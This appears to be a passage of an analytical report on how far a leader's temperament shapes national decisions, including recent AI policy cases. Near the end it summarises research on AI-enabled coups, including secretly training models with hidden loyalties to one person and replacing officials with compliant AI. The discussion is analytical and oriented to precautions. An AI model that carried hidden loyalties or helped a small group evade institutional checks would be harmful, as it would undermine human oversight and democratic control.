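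Leaders have reasons to keep an official who disagrees with them, such as that person's expertise or credibility with the other party. *Foreign Policy Appointments* points out that a president can remove a defense secretary at will, so any power the secretary seems to hold needs an explanation. Leaders can also keep an official but reduce that person's influence. *The Role of Advisors* (China and the World Program, 2025) summarises research on how leaders design decision-making to control what advisers can do, much as Nixon did by going around Laird.

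A leader's power to dismiss officials also makes their refusals less effective. In October 1973 Nixon ordered Elliot Richardson, by then attorney general, to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy also refused, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. If each official has an even chance of refusing, independently of the others, all three will refuse only one time in eight. Still, the public outcry over the resignations forced Nixon to accept another prosecutor.

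In his first term, Trump appointed several senior officials who had independent reputations and did not share his views. One was James Mattis, a retired general who became his first defense secretary. Woodward reported that after the Syrian chemical attack of April 2017, Trump wanted to kill Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and Mattis steered him towards a limited strike. Trump denied this in 2018 but said in 2020 that he had wanted to kill Assad and Mattis had opposed it. Mattis resigned in December 2018, the day after Trump announced that American troops would leave Syria. Mark Esper, a later defense secretary, publicly opposed using active-duty troops against protesters in June 2020, and Trump fired him days after losing the November election.

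Trump put more weight on loyalty in his second term. He chose Pete Hegseth, a Fox News presenter and former National Guard officer who had defended him on television, as defense secretary. In February 2025 he dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Charles Q. Brown, well before Brown's term ended. Hegseth also moved to replace the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and said he did not want them to be "roadblocks". Officers rely on those lawyers when deciding whether to refuse an order that may be illegal.

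Even after the new appointments, officials warned Trump before the attack on Iran in February 2026, and Vance and Caine raised concerns in July. But the accounts of those meetings do not describe officials delaying or refusing to carry out orders. This fits the view that loyal appointees restrain a leader less, although it is too early to be sure. Several of the first-term stories came out only in later books and interviews, and any officials who are stalling now would have good reason to keep quiet.

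### The democratic objection

Ford was furious when he learned what Schlesinger had told the journalists. He thought it "inexcusable" for a defense secretary to suggest that commanders might join in illegal action. General Bruce Palmer, who received the August 1974 messages, found them insulting. "Civilian supremacy was bred into me," he said in a 1987 conversation quoted by History News Network. Both men objected to the suggestion that the armed forces needed watching, but the principle of civilian control also counts against the officials who watch them. Voters elect a president and can later punish that president's party, but they can't elect or punish a general or a defense secretary. An official who secretly defeats the president's policy also makes it impossible for voters to know whom to blame.

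Officials who override a president may be less cautious than the president. James Jeffrey, Trump's envoy for Syria, said in 2020 that his team had played "shell games" to hide from US leaders how many American troops were still there. Trump wanted to leave and thought he had largely ended the deployment, but his officials kept the country in it despite the risk. People who admire Laird for stalling Nixon therefore need to explain why Jeffrey was wrong to do the same to Trump.

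Refusing an unlawful order is different from replacing the leader's policy with one's own. An official who openly refuses or resigns leaves the leader's authority intact, since the leader can appoint someone else and defend the decision in public. But one who lets the leader falsely believe an order is being carried out takes over the decision.

By this standard, Laird was entitled to threaten to resign, but not to halt the flights secretly and then evade orders to resume them. Schlesinger's instruction is harder to judge. The normal chain of command ran through the defense secretary, so he could reasonably insist that orders reach him. Using that role to block a lawful order would have gone too far. Milley's calls were proper if his superiors had approved them, but a serious promise to warn China of an attack would have been improper.

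This reply justifies only a narrow kind of restraint. Most of the gambles that worry people are lawful, or arguably lawful, and military law presumes that an order is legal. An officer who refuses to take part in a reckless but lawful war can expect a court martial. Civilian officials can resign, but that works only if losing them would seriously harm the leader. Losing Laird and Rogers would have seriously harmed Nixon in his first months as president, whereas Trump, with weeks left in office, could replace Esper with little harm to himself.

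## Which decisions a head of government takes personally

Richard Nixon took a personal interest in reconnaissance flights, and without it there would have been no orders for Melvin Laird to obstruct. Most government business never reaches the head of government. In 1919 Franklin Roosevelt, then a navy official, told Congress that no president had time to coordinate the hundreds of proposals coming from the departments. By 1939 the Bureau of the Budget was processing departments' comments for the president on about 2,400 bills and more than 400 drafts (Rudalevige 2020, *Central Clearance as Presidential Management*). A president who spent 15 minutes on each would have needed about 14 hours a week.

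Leaders' traits directly affect only the decisions they make themselves, though leaders can influence other decisions through the people they appoint. Suppose one standard deviation of risk appetite adds 8 percentage points to the probability of a gamble when the leader decides, and nothing when officials do. If the leader decides one case in four, a study of all cases will find an effect of 2 points. The effect was also 2 points under full constraint in the first section's model, but in this example nobody has restrained the leader.

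### Finding out who decides

Margaret Hermann, Charles Hermann and Joe Hagan developed a framework in the 1980s for identifying who makes a given foreign policy decision. In *Who Makes Foreign Policy Decisions and How*, Hermann and Hermann (1989) look for the "ultimate decision unit", the person or people who can commit the government's resources and whom nobody else in the government can easily overrule. This unit takes one of three forms.

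| Decision unit | Who decides | When outsiders have little influence |
|---|---|---|
| Predominant leader | One person, whatever the others think | The leader ignores unwelcome information |
| Single group | Members of one body, such as a cabinet or politburo | The members agree quickly |
| Coalition | Separate actors, none of whom can act alone | The actors reject each other's right to share power, and usually deadlock |

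To identify the decision unit, a researcher takes a specific problem and asks whether any individual could settle it despite opposition. If so, the researcher checks whether that person gets involved, stays involved after setting the general direction, and gives nobody else a veto. A leader who passes these checks is the decision unit. Otherwise, the researcher looks for a single group that includes everyone whose support is essential. If there is no such group, the decision unit is a coalition.

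These rules are based on real power rather than formal rank. If a minister approves an official's plan without examining the alternatives, the official is the decision unit. Foreign governments can also belong to the unit. For some economic questions in the 1960s, the data list the Philippine president "and the Americans" as joint decision-makers.

Beasley, Kaarbo and colleagues (2001), in *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking*, report that applying the framework led analysts to the historical outcome in 54 of 65 case studies. This is weak evidence of predictive power, because the cases were not a representative sample and the analysts, mostly graduate students, worked from accounts of what had happened. The framework is more useful for correcting assumptions about who is in charge. When Iranian students seized the American embassy in 1979, officials in Washington thought they were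 dealing with Ayatollah Khomeini alone, but several factions were competing for control of the decision.

It can also be hard to distinguish a leader with advisers from a group. Hermann, Stein and colleagues note in *Resolve, Accept or Avoid Effects of Group Conflict* that if a group is present throughout a leader's deliberations, the decision may be collective.

Hermann and Hermann also tested whether the type of unit affects policy, using 5,185 actions by 25 countries between 1959 and 1968. Single groups acted with the most hostility, predominant leaders with less, and coalitions with the least. The differences were statistically significant, but the type of unit and its openness to outsiders together account for only about 1 percent of the variation in hostility. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a cabinet will be more cautious than a prime minister. Psychology experiments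 also show that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction most members already favoured.

### What brings a decision to the leader

According to Hermann and colleagues, powerful leaders take charge of foreign policy when they have a general interest in it, when the regime faces a crisis, when the matter involves a summit or similar diplomacy, or when they care about the particular issue. Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator, had little interest in foreign affairs and left most of them to his ministers, but he stepped in when Spain renegotiated the agreements on American military bases, which were critical to his regime. A leader's interests therefore help determine which decisions the leader's other traits can affect.

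Many scholars have observed that authority moves to the top of government in a crisis, even in democracies. Hermann and colleagues cite Margaret Thatcher's growing authority after Argentina invaded the Falklands. But Beasley and colleagues treat the British response as one the cabinet agreed on from the outset. If so, Thatcher's prominence shows little about whether her own preferences changed the outcome.

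The statistical evidence on crises is limited, despite the many examples. Hermann and Hermann asked one expert per country about its usual procedures, rather than observing who handled each of their 5,185 actions. They assumed that critical problems were more likely to go to the top of government, so their data cannot test that assumption. Hermann and Dayton (2014), in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, compared 81 crises with one another, but not with calmer times, and found that perceived urgency and surprise helped to shape how policymakers made decisions.

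Public attention can have a similar effect. In February 1963 John F. Kennedy sent Congress a broad but weak set of civil rights proposals. *Managing the President's Program* (Rudalevige 2002) describes how he spent long sessions with his advisers working out tougher measures as protests grew that spring and met armed resistance. But public attention and the danger of violence rose together, so it is unclear from this case how much each contributed.

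When ministries disagree, the decision moves up if someone above them can settle it. In a coalition government there may be no such person. When NATO wanted to place cruise missiles in the Netherlands in the 1980s, the parties in the Dutch cabinet could not agree, and the decision stalled until domestic opposition had calmed down. Even in Washington, a dispute that departments pass upward may go no further than the president's staff. Rudalevige's work on the Budget Bureau shows how the presidency gained control over departments, which is different from the president deciding in person.

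### What keeps a decision lower down

Routine matters usually stay with officials because leaders have little time. In the 1960s data, Switzerland's transport ministry decided questions of international transport, and its finance ministry and national bank jointly handled international finance. The pattern is plausible, but this example rests on one expert's judgment about one unusually decentralised country.

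Routine decisions can still have large consequences. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013) reports that India's Atomic Energy Commission decided in 1969 to build a small reactor without asking the prime minister, Indira Gandhi. Such decisions can make a nuclear weapon easier to build before any leader has decided to have one.

The balance between leaders and departments shifts in both directions. Rudalevige argues that American presidents bring policymaking into the White House under some conditions and leave it to departments under others. In late 1953 Dwight Eisenhower's health and welfare department drew up a plan to expand old-age pensions, presented it to the cabinet and got his approval. In 1993 Bill Clinton assigned his health care plan to a White House task force led by his wife, Hillary Clinton, and an aide, Ira Magaziner.

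Clinton's plan is also evidence against the idea that leaders leave complex decisions to experts. Health insurance is highly technical, and the government had a department full of specialists in it. But Magaziner kept even the technical analysis inside the White House and insisted on controlling what the cabinet knew.

### Whether complexity protects against personal rule

When a leader does not understand a subject, experts can gain power over it because they choose which options to present and can explain why the others will not work. But their influence depends on the quality of their advice. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* describes an experiment with 40 three-person teams, each with a leader, an expert and a member without power. Competent experts were more likely to be named the most influential person, but when the expert was incompetent, the leader was more likely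 to be named. These teams differ greatly from a government, where a leader may also be unable to tell which experts are competent.

A leader can bypass the experts by relying on one trusted person, as Clinton did, or on a simple comparison. Anthony Eden likened Nasser to Mussolini, which reduced a complicated dispute over the Suez Canal to a familiar choice between resistance and appeasement.

Nuclear weapons programmes are a good test of whether complexity keeps leaders from making decisions personally, because they are among the most complex projects a state can attempt. If it does, the type of ruler should make little difference to which states try to build a bomb.

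In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argue that personalist rule makes a large difference to whether a state pursues nuclear weapons, because personalist dictators fear for the survival of their regimes and face few people who can block them. In an earlier draft, Way and Weeks (2012) also argue that a strong conventional army might overthrow such a ruler, whereas nuclear scientists are much less of a threat.

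Way and Weeks's draft compares regimes from 1946 to 2009 using two lists of nuclear programmes. On one list, personalist regimes pursued the bomb in 5.4 percent of years and other regimes in 2.7 percent. On the other, the figures were 7 and 2.1 percent. Part of this gap could arise because personalist regimes run their programmes badly and take longer. Libya's, for example, lasted from 1970 to 2003 and never produced a weapon. Way and Weeks therefore also looked only at when programmes began. In their basic model, personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely as others to start one in a given year. However, the lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

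### Former rebels and the bomb

Way and Weeks compare types of regime. Fuhrmann and Horowitz instead look at leaders' own pasts. In a study of 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000, they found that former rebels were about six times as likely as others to pursue nuclear weapons, after adjusting for factors such as alliances, wealth and civil war. They suggest that rebels learn to prize independence, distrust allies' promises and tolerate risk. Mao Zedong, for example, feared that countries without the bomb would have to obey those that had it.

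The result also holds when Fuhrmann and Horowitz leave out personalist regimes. They point out that nuclear programmes are so secret that leaders have wide discretion even in democracies. In January 1947 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and five other ministers decided to build a bomb without consulting the full cabinet. Parliament learned of the decision 16 months later. In the framework's terms, a single group made the decision, but Attlee had chosen its members.

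The evidence for an effect of rebel experience is weaker than the number of leaders suggests. Only 41 of them pursued nuclear weapons, and 29 of those were former rebels. Seven of the 29 governed France between 1954 and 1959, and six were Yugoslav heads of state who rotated yearly in the 1980s, so these 13 people did not make 13 independent decisions. Most of them had also resisted the Axis occupation of their countries in the Second World War, so their rebel past may reflect their generation more than their temperament.

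Fuhrmann and Horowitz get a similar result when they count only the start of nuclear weapons programmes, which reduces the problem, and when they compare leaders of the same country. But there were fewer than 20 starts, and countries that fought for independence may want both nuclear weapons and a former rebel as leader.

### Starting a project and making it work

Complexity did much more to limit what rulers could achieve after they had ordered a bomb. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes two dictators who knew nothing about nuclear science and could not tell how their programmes were going. Scientists usually ran the work with little interference and passed on only selected information. In 1985 Iraq's leading scientists promised Saddam Hussein a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. Two years later they knew they would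 miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell him.

Saddam eventually put his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, in charge. Kamil got results partly by ignoring Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad. In autumn 1990 he falsely told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of having nuclear weapons. Relying on a trusted adviser gave Saddam more control over the scientists but left him dependent on what Kamil chose to tell him.

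Personal rule also damages the institutions that complex projects need. Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* finds that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 failed, and argues that rulers in developing countries often undermined their scientists' professionalism.

The complexity of building a bomb therefore offers some protection against a ruler obtaining one, but little against him trying, which is dangerous in itself. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam became more determined to build a bomb. His ignorance of physics did not limit him in simpler matters, such as the invasion of Kuwait, which he ordered in August 1990 and his army completed in about two days. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not ordered the invasion.

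### Interest rates and legal delegation

Interest rates are another technical subject, but in many countries the law has a central bank set them. Britain shows the effect of delegation, because the subject was just as technical before the government delegated the decision as it was afterwards. On 16 September 1992, as investors sold the pound, John Major's government raised the rate from 10 to 12 percent and announced a further rise to 15 percent within a few hours. Since 1997, a nine-member committee at the Bank of England has set the rate by majority vote. The government still chooses the inflation target and can take back control of the rate in extreme circumstances.

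Delegation protects a decision only if the leader cannot easily replace the people who make it. Turkey's central bank was independent by law, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believed that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what most economists think. He dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The bank then cut its main rate from 19 to 14 percent in the last four months of 2021. Neither its legal independence nor the complexity of monetary policy had kept Erdoğan from imposing his simple theory. Annual inflation passed 80 percent the following year, though higher energy prices also contributed.

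These cases are consistent with Jones and Olken's finding that inflation shifted after the deaths of autocrats but not of democratic leaders. They do not prove that delegation was the cause, since governments that do not interfere with a central bank may respect other limits too.

### Four questions to ask about a decision

A reader can judge how much one person's temperament can affect a decision by asking who can start it, who must sign it, who must carry it out and who will notice it.

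| Question | Iraq's bomb programme under Saddam | An American nuclear launch | British interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it? | Saddam | The president | The Bank's committee |
| Who must sign? | Nobody else | Nobody else | A majority of nine members |
| Who must carry it out? | Thousands of people, over many years | A few officers and crews, within minutes | Bank staff |
| Who will notice? | Few people at first | Everyone, but too late | Everyone, at once |

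A leader's traits can affect a decision most when the leader can start alone, needs no one's signature, depends on few people and can act before anyone outside notices. These conditions should be judged by what happens in practice. A required signature is not a check if the leader can dismiss anyone who withholds it. Erdoğan, for example, dismissed people who withheld theirs. Needing many people to carry out a decision is a check only if they understand what they are doing and can safely refuse or stall. Iraq's scientists could hide their delays from Saddam, but they could not cancel the programme.

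The answers can also change as a project goes on. A ruler may be able to order nuclear research in secret, but a full-scale underground test will show up on other countries' seismographs.

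## When a leader's psychology would dominate national decisions on AI

Governments made several important decisions about AI in 2025 and 2026, and for some of them we can reconstruct who decided and who could have refused. These cases are the only direct evidence on whether leaders' traits affect national AI policy. There are too few for statistical analysis, so any wider claim has to rely on research on war and economic growth.

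### Selling Nvidia's chips to China

Companies train and run advanced AI on specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. To sell powerful ones to China, Nvidia needs a licence from the Commerce Department, whose officials answer to the president. In 2025 Congress had no vote on individual licences.

Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes how the Trump administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier limits. Trump then bargained over the terms himself. In August he told reporters that he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20 percent of the revenue and had settled for 15. In December he announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government got 25 percent.

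The Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as having alleged links to the Chinese military.

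US approval did not guarantee that the chips would be shipped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that officials had marked the licences "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in one quarter but had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). The sales also required Beijing's cooperation. In 2025 Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

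Trump did not need anyone else in Washington to agree before he opened these sales, although Congress could have passed a law to stop them. It is harder to say which of his traits mattered, because a lasting trait cannot explain why he stopped the sales in April and allowed them in July. Still, a different president might well have refused the December deal, since Joe Biden's administration also allowed the H20 but banned chips as powerful as the H200.

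### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented case is the dispute between the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Most of the facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for either. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

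On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created mainly to keep out saboteurs, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

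The law required Hegseth to consult officials, consider milder measures and notify Congress before excluding a supplier. He announced his decision three days before the date on the four-page memo that justified it. Officials at about a dozen agencies, including the Treasury and NASA, began to carry out Trump's order within days. Yet on 4 March the under secretary who wrote the memo was still negotiating and told Anthropic "we are very close here".

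Two courts have since ruled differently. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk whatever its motives. Trump appointed both judges in the majority (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks it probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

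The dispute could have arisen under a more typical president, since many defence officials would object to a supplier that limits how they can use its product. But Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier, and the California court agreed that the department was free to choose one. The decision to punish the company across the whole government and its contractors therefore probably depended more on who was in charge. Whether it depended on Trump's temperament or Hegseth's is unclear, because Hegseth had threatened most of the penalties three days before Trump acted.

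### Two summits and a Cabinet committee

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House on 24 September 2026. In public, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Axios reported that the US announced an AI dialogue between the two governments and a channel for handling AI incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

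Trump did not need a Senate vote for an understanding of this kind, and he or a successor could drop it without one. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whom Xi consulted. But the content of the understanding probably had little to do with Trump's character, because Biden, a very different president, had agreed with Xi in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

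In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, a group of ministers who can settle policy for the whole government. Chairing it gives his own views more influence over decisions on AI, but it also lets colleagues object. How much they restrain him will depend on which decisions he brings to them. Under Tony Blair, for example, the committee that should have examined the Iraq war never met.

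### China's rules for generative AI

The process behind China's 2023 rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) is unusually visible. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023 and invited comments for a month. The draft made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. Chinese scholars criticised it as too strict. In July the regulator and six other agencies issued a milder version. They asked companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy and exempted systems not offered to the public.

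In late April, between the two versions, the Politburo had called for attention to both the development of advanced AI and its risks. Officials may have taken this as a signal to relax the draft. There is no public evidence that Xi intervened personally, although he heads the party commission that the regulator serves. Ministries seem to have worked out the details among themselves, even under a leader who has concentrated so much power.

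The case of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, is a better guide than rules for chatbots to what would happen if an AI company defied the party. In November 2020 regulators halted Ant's huge share sale, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi made the decision himself.

### The argument in four premises

These cases suggest an argument about when one person's psychology would dominate a country's decisions on AI. It has four premises:

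1. The decision reaches the leader personally.
2. The leader can carry it out without anyone else's consent.
3. Insiders cannot punish the leader for it.
4. The decision is hard to reverse.

If the first two conditions hold, the leader's preference becomes policy. The third removes the fear that might have made the leader hold back, and the fourth makes the effect last. A decision survives for two years on average if other institutions have an even chance of reversing it each year, and for twenty years if the chance is one in twenty.

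Even then, the leader's character matters only if another leader would have chosen differently, which was Greenstein's second question. Biden and Trump made similar promises with Xi, so those promises don't meet this condition. The H200 sales are the best candidate for a decision that another leader would not have made.

The first two premises can be checked against recorded decisions on AI. The third rests on the research on dictators' wars and monarchs' ability, so applying it to AI is an inference. The fourth is mostly conjecture, because no government has yet made a decision on AI that later leaders clearly wanted to undo but could not.

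Whether the third premise holds depends mainly on the country. It fails in Britain, where a prime minister's own MPs can remove him. In the United States, officials can leak or resign but can rarely do more, and the president can dismiss them. The premise probably holds in China under Xi.

The table applies the first two premises to each country and the fourth to each kind of decision. "Observed" means a government has already acted as the entry describes. "Inferred" means the entry is based on the law, a comparable case or research on other subjects.

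| Decision | United States | China | Britain | Hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences for chips | President can decide alone (observed) | Officials steer what companies buy (observed); Xi could overrule them (inferred) | Ministers decide, but Britain controls few AI chips (inferred) | Only after delivery (inferred) |
| Military use | President and defense secretary decide, courts review later (observed) | Xi decides as head of the armed forces (inferred) | Prime minister decides, but cabinet can object (inferred) | A contract, no; an attack, yes (inferred) |
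| Limits on training | President can demand reports (observed); a ban probably needs Congress (inferred) | Agencies write rules (observed); Xi could overrule them (inferred) | Parliament would have to pass a law (inferred) | Limits, no; the release of a dangerous model, yes (conjecture) |
| Emergency control of AI companies | President can order it, but courts may stop it (inferred) | Xi could order it alone (inferred) | Parliament must approve emergency rules within seven days (inferred) | Partly, since experts may leave (conjecture) |
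| International agreements | President can make an informal one alone (observed); a treaty needs 67 senators (inferred) | Xi can make an informal one himself (observed) | Prime minister can sign, Parliament can delay a treaty (inferred) | Informal ones, no; treaties, somewhat (inferred) |

China comes closest to meeting the first three premises in every row, although this is mostly inference, and it is unclear whether the one well-documented decision reached Xi. Britain is furthest from meeting them. In the United States, it depends on the decision. A president acting alone can approve a chip sale or make a promise at a summit, but would struggle to stop a company from training a model.

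The entry on training limits is based partly on an order Biden signed in October 2023, which required companies to report to the government when they trained models with more than a certain amount of computing power. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A president could therefore impose or remove a reporting rule alone, so policy differed clearly between the two leaders but was easy to reverse.

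The entry on emergency control relies on President Harry Truman's seizure of most US steel mills in April 1952, which he ordered to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal eight weeks later, and he gave the mills back. That was fast for a court, but a government that controlled an AI company for eight weeks could copy its models, and a court could not be sure of getting every copy back.

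### Companies as a check and as a target

In most earlier gambles, such as Suez, the state already owned the weapons and employed the experts. Private companies hold the most advanced AI models and employ most of the people who understand them, so a leader who wants to use AI has to deal with those companies.

A company's refusal can restrain a leader. Anthropic's refusal stopped the Pentagon from getting Claude on the terms it wanted, and Trump had to give departments that already relied on Claude up to six months to stop using it. But the restraint was limited. The California court found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter a model or switch it off once the department had it. Its two restrictions were promises in a contract. A company's main leverage is its control over the next version, which the government needs because, as the appeals court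 said, the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber".

A refusal also matters less if a competitor will agree. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Suppose four companies could do a job, and each has an even chance of refusing an improper request, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is one in 16. If the government punishes the first to refuse, and each of the others then has a one-in-four chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse falls to one in 128. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

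With only one or two suppliers, the government has fewer alternatives, but the leader also has fewer people to pressure. Hegseth threatened both to ban Anthropic as a danger and to conscript it as essential. These threats make sense as bargaining because they left the company no safe way to refuse, though the California court thought the two positions hard to reconcile. Huang's talks with Trump were friendlier but similar in form, in that one executive needed a licence that one politician could grant.

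A leader's power over companies varies between countries. The Ant case suggests that Chinese executives cannot refuse Xi for long. A British prime minister has much less power over the leading AI companies, because they are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company.

Relying on companies also raises a democratic objection. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California court paid too little attention to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters did not choose Anthropic's chief executive and cannot remove him. If companies could veto military policy, the country would depend on the psychology of a few executives as well as that of its leader. The objection is strong when a supplier interferes with operations already under way, but weaker when it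 states its terms in advance and offers to leave, because the government can then buy from someone else.

### Speed and secrecy

Courts and Congress have reacted slowly to decisions on AI. Hegseth's ultimatum and Trump's order to all federal agencies were three days apart, and the California court ruled on the order six months later. A House committee published figures on the chip licences in November 2026, almost six months after the last approval they covered. Deccan Chronicle calls the release unusual.

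Safety policy has been partly secret too. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on confidential safety measures, and that lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a safeguard's details can help people defeat it. But the secrecy also prevents legislators from judging whether the president is taking a gamble.

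Legislatures can limit a leader's influence by setting rules before a crisis. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence law with rules for military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would prohibit AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also require autonomous weapons to let human operators intervene or stop them, and the Pentagon to keep a record of failures and near misses.

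These rules would limit what a president could delegate to a machine, but not what the president could order in person. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's was still a committee draft.

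Secrecy may become a larger problem if AI progress speeds up. If a government learned that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might have only weeks to respond, and its leader could plausibly claim there was no time to consult. This is conjecture. None of the decisions described here was urgent, since Trump could have waited a month to approve the H200 and the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for more than a year.

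### AI in place of officials and soldiers

The most far-reaching argument is that a leader would need fewer people to cooperate if AI systems could do the work of officials and soldiers. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, could obstruct him because Nixon needed the Defense Department to fly the planes. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners failed to seize power in Moscow partly because an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament.

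*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops this argument by describing three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone could secretly train a system to serve one person while it appears to serve the state. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. The same reasoning applies to a lawful leader who wants to start a reckless war.

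An example with invented numbers shows why staff size matters. Suppose a secret and illegal operation needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people are needed, that chance rises to 82 percent.

The AI systems themselves might refuse, but copies of one model would tend to behave alike, so a thousand copies would not provide a thousand independent chances of refusal. If the model has a 1 percent chance of refusing and all the copies act together, the chance of success falls only from 82 to 81 percent. But if its developers have trained the model to refuse illegal orders reliably, all the copies will refuse, which no army could guarantee of its soldiers. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose such training in *Law-Following AI* (2025).

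Whoever controls the model's training therefore controls the check, so the Anthropic rulings matter beyond one contract. The appeals court's majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk if it might change a product in ways that prevent the government from using it, even with good intentions. A government could try to apply the same reasoning to a company that trained its model to refuse certain orders. A refusal is easier to defend in court if the order was illegal, but the model would have to judge whether it was, probably without knowing all the facts.

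One criticism is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for this to happen soon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations change how they work far more slowly than researchers improve the technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. AI has improved very quickly since then, so the objection now depends on the habits of ministries and armies. Those habits are a real obstacle, but a leader who wanted to escape officials' control would have a strong motive to overcome them.

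Critics can also point out that seizing power takes more than labour. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that coups depend on expectations, because soldiers tend to join whichever side they think will win. AI could influence those expectations, but it would not make millions of citizens, foreign governments and rival commanders accept the result. A leader would still depend on the engineers who maintain the systems and the companies that run the data centres. These people could become the new insiders. They would be easier to watch than today's generals and senior officials because there would be fewer of them, but each would be harder to replace.

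No leader has yet escaped restraint by replacing officials and soldiers with AI. The evidence that officials and soldiers restrain leaders comes from real cases, and it is reasonable to infer that restraint weakens when a leader needs fewer of them. It is conjecture that AI will replace enough people to matter and that a leader will control it. Davidson and his co-authors suggest precautions that would impose little burden even if their concern is mistaken, such as checking models for hidden loyalties and ensuring that no group has sole access to the most powerful systems.

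### When the leader wants caution

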